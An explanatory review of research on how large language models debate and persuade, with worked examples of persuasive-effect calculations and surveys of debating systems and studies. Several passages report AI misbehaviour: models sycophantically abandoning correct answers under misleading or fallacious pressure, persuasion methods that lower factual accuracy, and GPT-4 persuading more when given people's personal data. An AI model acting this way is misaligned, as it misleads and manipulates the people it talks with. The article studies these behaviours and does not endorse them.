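# How well large language models debate and how much they understand

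## What a debate is and how persuasion and understanding are measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. When someone writes to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the chatbot's software sends the model the conversation so far. The model then produces a reply one token at a time, computing each token from the conversation and the tokens it has already produced.

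Large language models can defend one side of an argument over many exchanges, and people who argue with them sometimes change their minds. Whether the models understand what they are arguing about is disputed. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) describes critics who regard LLMs as "stochastic parrots" that string likely words together without understanding them. It also describes the reply that this criticism assumes words get their meaning by referring to things in the world, which may not be essential to language or abstract thought. Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute, but they can establish what a particular model does if the experimenters define beforehand what counts as winning an argument and what counts as understanding it. Most published experiments used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their results may not apply to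 newer models.

### Debates and persuasive conversations

In a debate, two sides defend opposed positions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a strict format in which two debaters each defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds and try to persuade a judge, the person or model that decides the winner. The instructions forbid the debaters to concede.

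Studies differ in how they assign sides. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) paired participants with either a human or an LLM opponent and assigned sides at random, regardless of the participants' own views. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) let participants bring their own topics, preferably ones they felt strongly about, and had the model take the other side. A person arguing a randomly assigned position may have no stake in it, so a change of mind probably means less than it would in someone defending a conviction.

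In a persuasive conversation only one side has a job to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants how far they agreed with a statement about UK policy, put them in a text chat with a human or AI persuader, and then asked again. The participant could argue back, ask questions or mostly listen. Nobody declared a winner, and after the second turn the participant was free to leave. The typical conversation ran to six turns and 14 minutes, a turn being one message from each side. (Some researchers count each side's message as a turn of its own, which doubles the number for the same amount of talk.)

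The difference matters when comparing results, because a debater has a reason to resist whatever the other side says. Someone in a persuasive conversation doesn't have to resist and may be happy to learn something.

### Rules of debate and the commitment store

Most arguments with chatbots are informal, without rules about which replies are allowed. Philosophers and computer scientists have also written stricter games, called formal dialogue models, with rules for which moves each side may make and what each move commits that side to. De Wynter and Yuan gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, a formal dialogue model called "DE", which was designed for educational debate. Its moves include asserting a statement P, asking whether P, challenging it ("Why P?"), withdrawing it, and demanding that the other side resolve whether P holds. If one side asks whether P, the other may answer only "P", "not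 P" or "no commitment".

To enforce such rules, somebody has to keep track of what each side has accepted. That running record is the commitment store, an idea that *Risk Agoras* (2013) traces to work by the logician Charles Hamblin in 1971. It holds the statements a debater must now either defend or withdraw. Dialogue games generally make it visible to everyone taking part, as *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) notes. Here is an invented exchange between Ana and Ben, with the effect of each move on the record:

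| Move | Words | Change in the commitment stores |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (Ana) | "City buses should be free." | Ana's store gains "city buses should be free" |
| Challenge (Ben) | "Why should they be free?" | None |
| Reason (Ana) | "Because free buses would take cars off the road." | Ana's store gains "free buses would take cars off the road" |
| Concession (Ben) | "All right, city buses should be free." | Ben's store gains "city buses should be free" |

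*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses debate rules from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. Under these rules, a side wins when its opponent accepts its original claim or withdraws the opposing one, so Ben's last move ends the debate. If Ben had accepted only that free buses would take cars off the road, the debate would have continued, but he could not have denied that point without first withdrawing his acceptance. He could also have asked "why?" again, this time about the cars, and Ana would have had to give another reason.

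A debater's commitments can differ from their beliefs. Ben may concede because he has run out of replies and still think that free buses are a terrible idea.

### What researchers measure when the argument is over

Researchers measure persuasiveness in different ways. After an argument, some ask the participants whether their beliefs have changed. Others put the same question to an audience that read or heard the debate without taking part, or have someone name a winner. These measures can give different results.

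de Wynter and Yuan collected all of them. Among participants who debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, which is roughly three debates out of 28. The researchers then turned the transcripts into audio and played them to fifteen listeners, and on average seven of the fifteen reported a change of mind after a given debate. These are small numbers. Still, a gap in this direction is what one would expect, since the participants had brought opinions they cared about and had just spent some ten turns defending them, and the listeners had done neither. On who had won, the listeners agreed rather little.

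Verdicts and beliefs can also differ because a verdict compares two performances. A listener can think the side she disagrees with argued better and still keep her opinion, while one who agreed with the winner from the start was already persuaded. A poor case can beat a worse one without convincing anybody. Still, verdicts and beliefs are related. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates (formal debates for and against a motion) between Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, and 20 experienced human debaters. The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had named the winner, human or machine. This doesn't show whether raters changed their opinions because they thought one side argued better, or thought it argued better because it had changed their opinions.

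Results also depend heavily on who judges the debate. Robinson and colleagues ranked 13 human debaters and nine LLM set-ups twice, once by asking a crowd which speaker was more persuasive in short excerpts and once by who had won under the formal rules. The crowd ranked all nine LLM set-ups above every human, but a human came first under the formal rules.

How much a chatbot changes people's beliefs may not predict how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people in the UK to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Calling one chatbot more persuasive than another therefore means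 little without saying which outcome was measured.

### How to compute a persuasive effect

Most large experiments on belief use the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment group, which talks with the persuader, or a control group, which doesn't. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement that the conversation caused, in percentage points.

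In a made-up example, four people talk with a model that argues for the statement "city buses should be free", and four others talk with a model about gardening.

| Group | Ratings before | Mean before | Ratings after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 30, 50, 60, 40 | 45 | 45, 55, 70, 50 | 55 |
| Control | 35, 45, 55, 45 | 45 | 38, 46, 57, 47 | 47 |

The treatment group rose by 10 points, and it is tempting to stop there. But the control group rose by 2 with nobody trying to persuade it. Perhaps the first question set people thinking, or they use the scale a little differently the second time, or a pleasant chat left them in an agreeable mood. Whatever the cause, it presumably acted on the treatment group too, so the calculation takes it out:

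persuasive effect = mean after (treatment) − mean after (control) = 55 − 47 = 8 percentage points.

This subtraction works because both groups started at 45. If the treatment group had started at 48, part of its final lead would have been there from the start. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that predicts each final rating from the first rating, the issue, the group and the number of conversations the participant had already had. The model also allows for differences between individual persuaders and participants. With four people in each group, an 8-point effect could easily be luck, so they used far more people and aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each class of human persuader.

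Control groups differ between studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the control group had no persuasive conversation. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, which also controls for any effect of simply chatting with a machine.

An effect of 8 points is an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. In the example, everyone in the treatment group moved by between 5 and 15 points, but nobody crossed the scale's midpoint. The same average could come from one person in ten moving by 80 points. The 11% in de Wynter and Yuan's experiment therefore can't be compared directly with a persuasive effect, because it is the share of people who said they had changed their minds, and the experiment had no comparison group that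 held a neutral chat.

Comparing two persuaders means subtracting one's effect from the other's. If a third group had talked with a human and ended at 52, the human's effect would be 5 points and the model's advantage would be 3 points.

### Four things that grasp of the subject can mean

Suppose a model argues for free buses and shifts people's opinions by 8 points. Asking whether it understands the subject could mean asking whether it knows about transport, whether its claims were true, whether it followed the argument, or whether it worked out whom it was arguing with. Each of these questions needs its own test, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on another.

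Subject knowledge means knowing the facts about the topic under debate and reasoning correctly about them. In a debate on free public transport, for example, it includes knowing what happened to passenger numbers in cities that abolished fares and why the result might differ elsewhere. The natural test is an exam with known answers, given separately from the debate so that the opponent's mistakes and the goal of winning don't affect the result. Persuasion experiments seldom include one. A large persuasive effect is weak evidence of subject knowledge, because the listeners are usually not experts and can't judge whether the claims are correct.

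Truthfulness concerns what the model asserts. A model with an excellent exam score may still invent a statistic when told to persuade, and one that knows little can avoid false claims by asserting little. The usual test is to extract the fact-checkable claims and look each one up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this for 466,769 claims made by LLMs, using GPT-4o together with professional fact-checkers, and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Asking listeners to judge truthfulness doesn't work, because in the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

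Argument comprehension means recognising which reasons support which conclusions, how strong those reasons are, and which points have already been answered. If Ben objects that free buses would cost too much, "they would reduce traffic" may be true and relevant to the debate, but it doesn't answer his objection. Someone who knows nothing about transport can see that. To test argument comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four LLMs mark the same debate transcripts. For each argument, they judged whether the debater gave reasons, whether these were consistent and relevant, whether they made the conclusion more likely, and whether the debater had dealt with the counterarguments. De Wynter and Yuan then compared the models' marks with the human ones, correcting for agreement expected by chance. This test depends on the human marks being reliable, and the annotators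 agreed with one another much more closely about the arguments than about who had won.

The last meaning is understanding the opponent. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others believe and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies a more active form, planning theory of mind, which means working out what another person knows and wants and using that to plan what to say. Ordinary persuasion can't test for it, because good general arguments will persuade many people even if the persuader has never considered what they think.

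Moore and colleagues therefore built a game in which general arguments are useless. The persuader must get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals by revealing facts about them. The target starts out preferring a wrong proposal and would prefer another wrong one if it learned all the facts, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and hold back others. Which facts to reveal depends on what the target already knows and values. When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 did very well if it could see the bot's knowledge and values. When it had to ask about them, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, most clearly when persuaders could see the targets' knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 swayed people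 through rhetoric, which the bot could not respond to.

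## How a model keeps a debate going over many turns

A language model stores nothing about a debate between replies, so its only record of what both sides have said is the transcript it receives each time, or as much of it as fits in its input. The debates between models in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) used a typical setup. For every speech, a template supplied the motion (the statement under debate), the speaker's side and role, the stage of the debate, the previous speech and the full history. It also included instructions to defend the assigned side, respond to the previous speaker and invent no statistics.

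### One turn, step by step

Once it has the transcript, the model has to find the point that needs an answer, choose a reply and write it. In a plain chatbot, any choosing happens inside the computation that produces the tokens, or in notes that some models write before they answer, rather than in separate stages that anyone could inspect. The steps are still useful to consider separately because each can go wrong in its own way.

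Suppose a model is defending free city buses. In its second message, it said the city would pay for them by raising parking charges. Its opponent now objects that higher charges would hurt shop workers who start before the first bus, and that free buses would be overcrowded.

A model can lose a commitment when the software replaces early messages with a summary to save space. The summary may leave out the parking charges, and the model may then say that the national government would pay. This can happen with a full transcript too, because the usual set-up has no list of what each side has accepted. Experimenters can impose formal rules from outside, as de Wynter and Yuan did with GPT-4 Turbo, but most don't.

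Next, the model may answer the objection about overcrowding but ignore the point about shop workers. When it chooses a reply, it may repeat for a third time that free buses would take cars off the road, suddenly agree that free buses are a bad idea, or start discussing the merits of electric buses. Each reply becomes part of the transcript, so a lapse in one turn can make the next one worse.

Some of these failures appeared in an early study, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), in which one model tried to persuade another to accept a claim. The persuader was told not to settle for agreeing to disagree, but as the debates went on, the two sides tended to find common ground or exchange pleasantries. The researchers added moderator models to check whether the debate was still on topic, whether it had turned into an exchange of courtesies and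 whether the debater was convinced. They also stopped every debate after ten rounds.

Those debates could grow longer than the models could accept. When that happened, another model summarised the oldest messages first and left only the opening message and the opponent's latest one untouched. Such a summary can lose details like a concession from round three. Current models accept far longer transcripts, so this problem has probably shrunk.

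### R-Debater: retrieving arguments from old debates

One remedy is to give each step to a separate call to a model. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this and adds a database of speeches from 1,000 formal Chinese-language debates. A model labels each speech with which of seven common patterns of argument it uses, such as an analogy, an expert's opinion or a bad consequence. Another call rates how well the speech uses them, from poor to excellent.

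To write its next speech, R-Debater takes the debate so far and the side it has to defend. It then works through four steps:

1. A model rewrites the opponent's speeches as short logical statements such as "Cause(A, B)", joins them into a chain of reasoning and lists the flaws in the chain.
2. Another call extracts keywords from the debate. The system searches the database with them, ranks the results by similarity to the current debate, and keeps examples whose patterns of argument have good ratings.
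3. The model drafts a speech from the debate history, the list of flaws and the retrieved examples.
4. A checking model decides whether the draft keeps to its side, is relevant and uses the patterns of argument properly. If it doesn't, another call revises it, and the check starts again.

In one debate about whether young employees should challenge workplace culture, the opponent argued that questioning the system would only cause disorder. In step 1, the model identified this as a false choice between obedience and chaos. In step 2, it retrieved an old speech about a technology company that had improved through employee feedback, and it used the idea in its new speech to argue that constructive questioning helps firms adapt. A simpler system, which pasted retrieved text into the prompt without analysing the opponent's argument, retrieved generic material about hierarchy and discipline.

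Step 1 should help with unanswered points, and step 4 with drift and sudden agreement. Lost commitments are addressed less. The checking model receives a summary of both sides' arguments, but the summary doesn't record what each side has conceded.

To measure the gains, Li and colleagues cut off the transcripts of 32 other debates and had each system write the next speech. They scored the speeches with InspireScore, an automatic measure whose total is the average of scores for persuasiveness, logic and factual support. All the systems in this table ran on GPT-4o:

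| System | Persuasiveness | Logic | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.757 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.641 |
| With simple retrieval | 0.761 | 0.939 | 0.609 | 0.770 |
| Agent4Debate (an earlier multi-agent system) | 0.821 | 0.913 | 0.631 | 0.783 |
| R-Debater | 0.842 | 0.997 | 0.627 | 0.822 |

About three-quarters of R-Debater's lead over plain GPT-4o comes from the facts score, and simple retrieval alone achieves nearly all of that improvement. The more elaborate components add a smaller gain, mostly in persuasiveness and logic. Attending to patterns of argument does seem to matter. In a version that ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini, removing that component lowered the total score from 0.831 to 0.528, while removing the search for flaws lowered it to 0.761.

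Li and colleagues also ran whole debates between R-Debater and Agent4Debate, since a system that writes a better next speech may not debate better overall. Debatrix, a judge based on a language model, gave R-Debater an overall score of 1.23 and Agent4Debate 0.77 (the two scores add up to 2). Twenty members of a university debating society also compared the systems and preferred R-Debater 76% of the time, against 16% for Agent4Debate and 8% for the plain model. However, they read only single speeches, and the percentages could come from as few as 38 choices. So there is some human evidence that R-Debater writes better speeches, but the evidence that it debates better from start to finish comes only from a language model's scores.

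### DeepDebater: dividing the work among agents

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, a system for a more demanding format, American policy debate. An affirmative team proposes a plan and a negative team attacks it, over eight speeches with cross-examinations. Debaters back their claims with "cards", which are long quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a short statement of what it is supposed to prove. DeepDebater can search more than three million cards from real tournaments.

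DeepDebater assigns each part of a speech to a small team of agents, which are copies of GPT-4.1 mini with different instructions. For the opening speech, one team writes the plan. Other teams look for evidence that the problem is serious, that nobody is solving it and that the plan would work. The negative side's agents receive the finished speech and prepare several arguments against it. They may argue that the plan falls outside the topic, would cause some new harm, is worse than a rival plan or rests on an objectionable philosophy.

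Within a team, agents write search queries, read the results, choose evidence and draft the argument. A reviewer criticises the draft, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer approves it or the team reaches a set number of attempts. For each later speech, the agents get the full transcript so far. Cross-examination uses a simpler conversation between two agents.

Roush and colleagues asked five experienced debate coaches to rate parts of the affirmative case without knowing who had written them. The coaches compared three of the system's arguments for the benefits of a plan with three written by people, and the researchers repeated the exercise three times. On a scale from 1 to 5, the system's arguments averaged 4.32 for quality and the human arguments 3.65. The system's arguments also scored higher for how faithfully their short statements summarised the evidence (4.81 against 4.05).

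The researchers then simulated 20 debates in which DeepDebater faced opening cases written by people, but no live human opponents. DeepDebater won 85% of them, including nine out of ten on the negative side and eight out of ten on the affirmative side. Here too the judge was a model, Google's Gemini. When Claude and GPT-4.1 judged the same transcripts, the reported win rates were 80% and 83%, although 83% can't be right for 20 debates unless some were ties.

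Agreement among three models is not very reassuring if all three are biased towards text written by models. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such a bias in essays. It compared pairs of essays, one by a person and one by a model, that made the same main argument. Five of six automatic evaluators favoured the model's essay in 89% to 100% of the debate questions, and the sixth, a measure of writing quality, showed no clear preference. The models' essays may really have been better, but the 85% is at best weak evidence of how DeepDebater would do in front of human judges.

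It is also unclear how much the division of labour helps, because none of these experiments compared DeepDebater with a single model using the same cards. R-Debater's results suggest that the evidence alone might account for a good part of the improvement.

### Do later speeches add new arguments?

A model can produce speech after speech without advancing the debate. Lai measured how often this happens, using 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship and six languages. The debaters were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, in two teams of two. Each debate had eight speeches, which Lai counts as eight turns, or four turns if a turn is one message from each side.

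The measure starts with a separate model that extracts one to four arguments from each speech. Another program, an embedding model, turns each argument's claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two claims is a number that reaches 1 when their lists match. For each claim in a speech, Lai finds the most similar claim from any earlier speech, and then averages:

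repetition score of a speech = average over its claims of (highest similarity to any earlier claim).

If a speech makes two claims, and their closest earlier matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the speech scores the average, 0.7. The first speech gets no score because no claims come before it. In one English debate, GPT-5.5 claimed that the quality of art can be assessed objectively. Two speeches later, its teammate, DeepSeek-V3.2, claimed that it can be evaluated objectively. The two claims had a similarity of 0.997.

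These are the average scores in each language, first with the ordinary instructions and then with an extra one to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off:

| Language | Ordinary instructions | With the request for something new |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.662 | 0.638 |
| Arabic | 0.637 | 0.621 |
| Spanish | 0.641 | 0.620 |
| French | 0.644 | 0.619 |
| Russian | 0.652 | 0.630 |
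| Chinese | 0.708 | 0.688 |

The scores rise as a debate goes on, partly because later claims have more earlier claims to resemble. Asking for novelty lowered the scores slightly in every language.

Human annotators checked 200 pairs of claims from the English and Chinese debates, which gives some sense of what a similarity score of 0.66 means in practice. After weighting the sample to represent the debates as a whole, Lai estimates that 21% of the English pairs made the same argument in substance (95% interval 13% to 29%) and about 56% were at least a partial repetition or an extension. The annotators' labels correlated only weakly with the similarity scores (0.195), so a high score can't show that any particular claim is redundant, especially since a good rebuttal often has to repeat the words it rebuts.

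Lai's main finding is that debates in Chinese return to earlier claims more than debates in English, but most of the measured gap probably comes from how embedding models represent Chinese sentences. The gap held for all four debaters and with three embedding models, whereas the other languages scored above or below English depending on the embedding model. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap fell from 0.047 to 0.009 on a sample of 30 motions, though a small part of it remained in every version of this test. The annotators' labels also showed no clear difference between the languages, with 17% of the Chinese pairs labelled the same argument in substance.

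Repetition seems to go with worse debates. A Gemini model that wasn't one of the debaters gave each debate marks out of 10. A rise of 0.01 in the repetition score went with a drop of 0.16 points for how well the arguments developed. Asking for something new raised that mark by about 0.9 points in both English and Chinese, but it clearly improved the marks for engaging with the other side only in English. In a small test on 20 motions, the same judge read only the first four speeches of each debate and gave about 8.2 for the quality of the arguments. Adding the other four speeches didn't measurably raise that mark. This may be partly because the judge gives high marks to everything, but the models may also have used up their best arguments halfway through.

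Opposing debaters may also use the same arguments. In one of Lai's Arabic debates, the two sides made almost the same claim in consecutive speeches. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap in essays on yes-or-no questions from a New York Times debate series. Model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, compared with 6.5% for humans.

Kim and colleagues also had a model label the role of every paragraph to see how writers handle rebuttal. They compared essays by five models with human ones from the New York Times series and from the Boston Review, whose essays are about three times as long.

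| What follows a rebuttal paragraph | New York Times: people | New York Times: models | Boston Review: people | Boston Review: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| A proposal for action | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |

In the short essays, the models were quicker than people to move from a rebuttal to a solution. In the long ones, they kept rebutting more than people did, so models don't always drop a rebuttal early. Because these were essays rather than debates, no opponent replied, and the writer could choose objections that were easy to answer.

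### Holding a position

A debater also has to keep its position under pressure, without defending it unreasonably. The oldest experiment here is LOGICOM, which Payandeh and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023. They used 100 controversial topics, each with two opposing claims. A persuader running on GPT-3.5 argued for each claim to a debater running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The debater had no side to defend and was instructed to examine the claim critically and say whether it agreed.

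In one condition the persuader argued normally. In another, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies such as personal attacks, false dilemmas and false information. The researchers repeated each debate three times.

| Debater | Convinced by normal arguments | Convinced by fallacious arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | 67% |

(The summary of the paper says that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often. The rates in the table imply 28% and 81%.)

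The helper might have made the messages more persuasive simply by revising them. To check, Payandeh and colleagues tried a helper that gave fair and logical advice. GPT-4 accepted 28% of the claims with the fallacious helper but not with the logical one, and fewer than 1% with the logical helper but not with the fallacious one. So the fallacies, or the false information among them, probably made the messages more persuasive. The normal arguments may have been a weak comparison, since the researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 didn't always use the best argument available. The moderator also sometimes misreported whether the debater agreed, and both debaters are now several generations old.

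On controversial topics, it is hard to say when a model ought to change its position. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In their test, DuET-PD, the model first answers a question, then gets three messages in a row arguing for a plausible wrong answer if it was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The messages use evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotional appeals, or merely repeat the assertion. After each message the model answers the question again, but the conversation it sees later doesn't include this check.

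These are the results after three messages on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from fields such as law, health and engineering:

| Model | Right at the start | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

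GPT-4o gave up about half of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 27%. It also rejected about one in seven valid corrections. Still, it accepted valid corrections 34 percentage points more often than it gave in to false claims, as the last two columns show. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 2 points. That model went along with almost every message, so its 99% rate of accepting corrections isn't evidence of good judgement.

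Tan and colleagues warn that newer open models are becoming more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The newer of the two Qwen models did give way more often when it was right, but it also accepted more valid corrections. All of these models are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

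Giving way in this test differs somewhat from losing a debate, because the models weren't told to defend their answers. An instruction never to concede might have stopped many of them from yielding, but it would presumably have made them reject valid corrections too. It is harder to make a model resist bad arguments and still accept good ones. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of both, rewarding it for refuting misleading messages and accepting correct ones. On a separate set of questions about safety, its accuracy after misleading messages rose from 4% to 77%.

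Models can also change their answers after just reading a debate. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides in four speeches, and asked a third copy for its opinion before and after, on a scale from -10 to 10. GPT-4's answers moved by 2.5 points on average, and by 3.4 when the debater defending the third copy's original opinion argued badly on purpose. The smallest Llama 3.1 model's answers moved by almost 9 points in both cases, so the quality of the arguments made little difference. Qwen2-72B's answers barely moved at all. Neither of these two models seems to have weighed the arguments carefully.

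### How long the debates were

"Many turns" has meant rather few in these experiments.

| Experiment | Format | Length | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payandeh and colleagues | One model tries to convince another | Up to 10 turns | Pleasantries, drift and yielding to fallacies |
| Roush and colleagues | Policy debate against human-written cases | 4 speeches per side, plus cross-examination | Lost 3 of 20 debates, according to a model |
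| Lai | Two teams of two models | 4 turns | Restated about one English argument in five |
| Tan and colleagues | Prepared messages about exam questions | 3 turns | Abandoned right answers |

Debates between people and models have been about as long, with some ten turns in de Wynter and Yuan's experiment. Lai's English debates were only about 800 words each, which would fit easily into any current model's input. The template also set whether each speech was an opening, a rebuttal or a closing, so the models never had to decide when a point was settled or when to stop.

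Within those limits, models can keep producing relevant speeches for their side, and the newest ones tested here did so in six languages. It is less clear whether they stay consistent, because none of these measures counts how often a debater contradicts something it said or conceded several turns earlier.

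## How debates with models change opponents and audiences

A debater can repeat or even contradict itself and still win people over. The best-known test of a debating machine in front of a live audience predates ChatGPT, and the machine lost.

### Project Debater's audience in 2019

In February 2019, IBM put its debating system, Project Debater, on stage against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion and world finalist. Project Debater wasn't a single large language model. IBM's engineers had built it from separate components that found arguments in a large collection of articles, arranged them into a speech and responded to the other side. It argued that governments should subsidise preschool, and Natarajan argued against. The audience voted before and after:

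| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |

The winner of such a debate is usually the side that gains the most support, so Natarajan won with a gain of 17 percentage points, although twice as many people still agreed with the machine's side as with his. The starting positions helped him, because Project Debater could gain at most 21 points while he could gain 87. Some of the people who favoured subsidies had also perhaps never heard a good case against subsidies. No second audience heard two humans debate the same motion, so it is hard to tell how much of the swing came from Natarajan being the better debater.

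The audience also voted on which debater had given them more enriching content, and Project Debater won by 58% to 20%. People apparently learned more from the machine even though they moved away from its position.

### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, did better in the Oxford-style debates that Belluzzo and colleagues arranged. Each debate had six turns, which probably means three speeches from each side. Five raters judged an anonymised version of each debate, naming a winner and scoring 11 qualities from 0 to 100.

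The model won 51.2% of the time, about what one would expect if the two sides were equally good. That can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is presumably a share of the 500 individual verdicts (256 of them).

The model had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters, ahead of 15 of the 20 humans. The humans' rankings are rough. If they shared the debates equally, each took part in five and received scores from about 25 raters, compared with 500 for the model, so one unusually good or bad debate could have moved a person several places.

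The raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They rated it level with the humans on most matters of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. So the model's presentation may have raised its average score without making its case more convincing, which would fit a win rate of about half.

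Raters tended to move towards the side they had named the winner, and a small calculation shows what this means for the audience as a whole. Suppose that every rater moves 10 points towards their chosen winner. If 51.2% choose the model and 48.8% choose the human, then

average shift towards the model's side = 0.512 × 10 − 0.488 × 10 = 0.24 points.

Every rater has moved by 10 points, but the average has barely changed because moves in opposite directions cancel out. A debate between well-matched sides can therefore change many opinions without changing the balance of opinion.

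Some raters may have adjusted their opinions to fit the verdict they had just given, since it is a little awkward to say that one side won and then report that it didn't influence them. The debates were also anonymised, so the result may not hold for an audience that knows which side is the machine, as Natarajan's did.

### What debating GPT-4 does to the opponent

To see how opponents react, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the United States for short written debates. (This is the full version of the experiment first described in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which had fewer participants.) The researchers varied three things at random:

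- whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4
- whether the opponent received personal data about the participant, namely gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation
- whether people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic.

The experiment had 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3), with 50 debates in each. Topics included whether the penny should stay in circulation, on which people had weak opinions, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions, on which they had strong ones.

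Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would have to defend. They then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its texts were shorter than the humans'. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

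Because some participants defended the proposition and others attacked it, Salvi and colleagues converted the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. For participants who defended the proposition, they subtracted the original rating from 6. If someone defends school uniforms and their agreement falls from 4 to 3, their converted rating rises from 2 to 3.

These are the results for all topics together. Each row gives a comparison with debates between two humans in which neither had personal data:

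| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement | 95% interval | Share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of the people who debated a human ended with a converted rating of 4 or 5. Their odds of doing so are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is a chance of 1.21 / 2.21, or about 55%. In this example, GPT-4 with personal data would bring 15 more people in every 100 to that level of agreement.

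The 64.4% is the same result in another form:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

The other two percentages in the last column come from the same formula. The 64.4% figure compares people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data to similar people who debated a human, in pairs of one from each group. Pairs in which both people end with the same level of agreement are ties and are excluded. In 64.4% of the remaining pairs, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more with their opponent. Ties are likely because the scale has only five points. If 40 of 100 pairs were tied, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 39 pairs, and the person who debated a human would agree more in about 21.

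So the 64.4% is neither the share of people GPT-4 persuaded nor the share of debates it won. Nobody picked a winner in these debates, but *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’: AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* (Ticong, 2025) treats the figure as a win rate.

GPT-4 can come out ahead in a pair without persuading anyone, if its opponent's position merely hardened less than that of the human's opponent. This seems to have mattered in practice, because in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up further from their opponent than they had started. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so participants had apparently moved toward positions they had only been told to defend. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier research in which opinions hardened when people expressed them or met disagreement.

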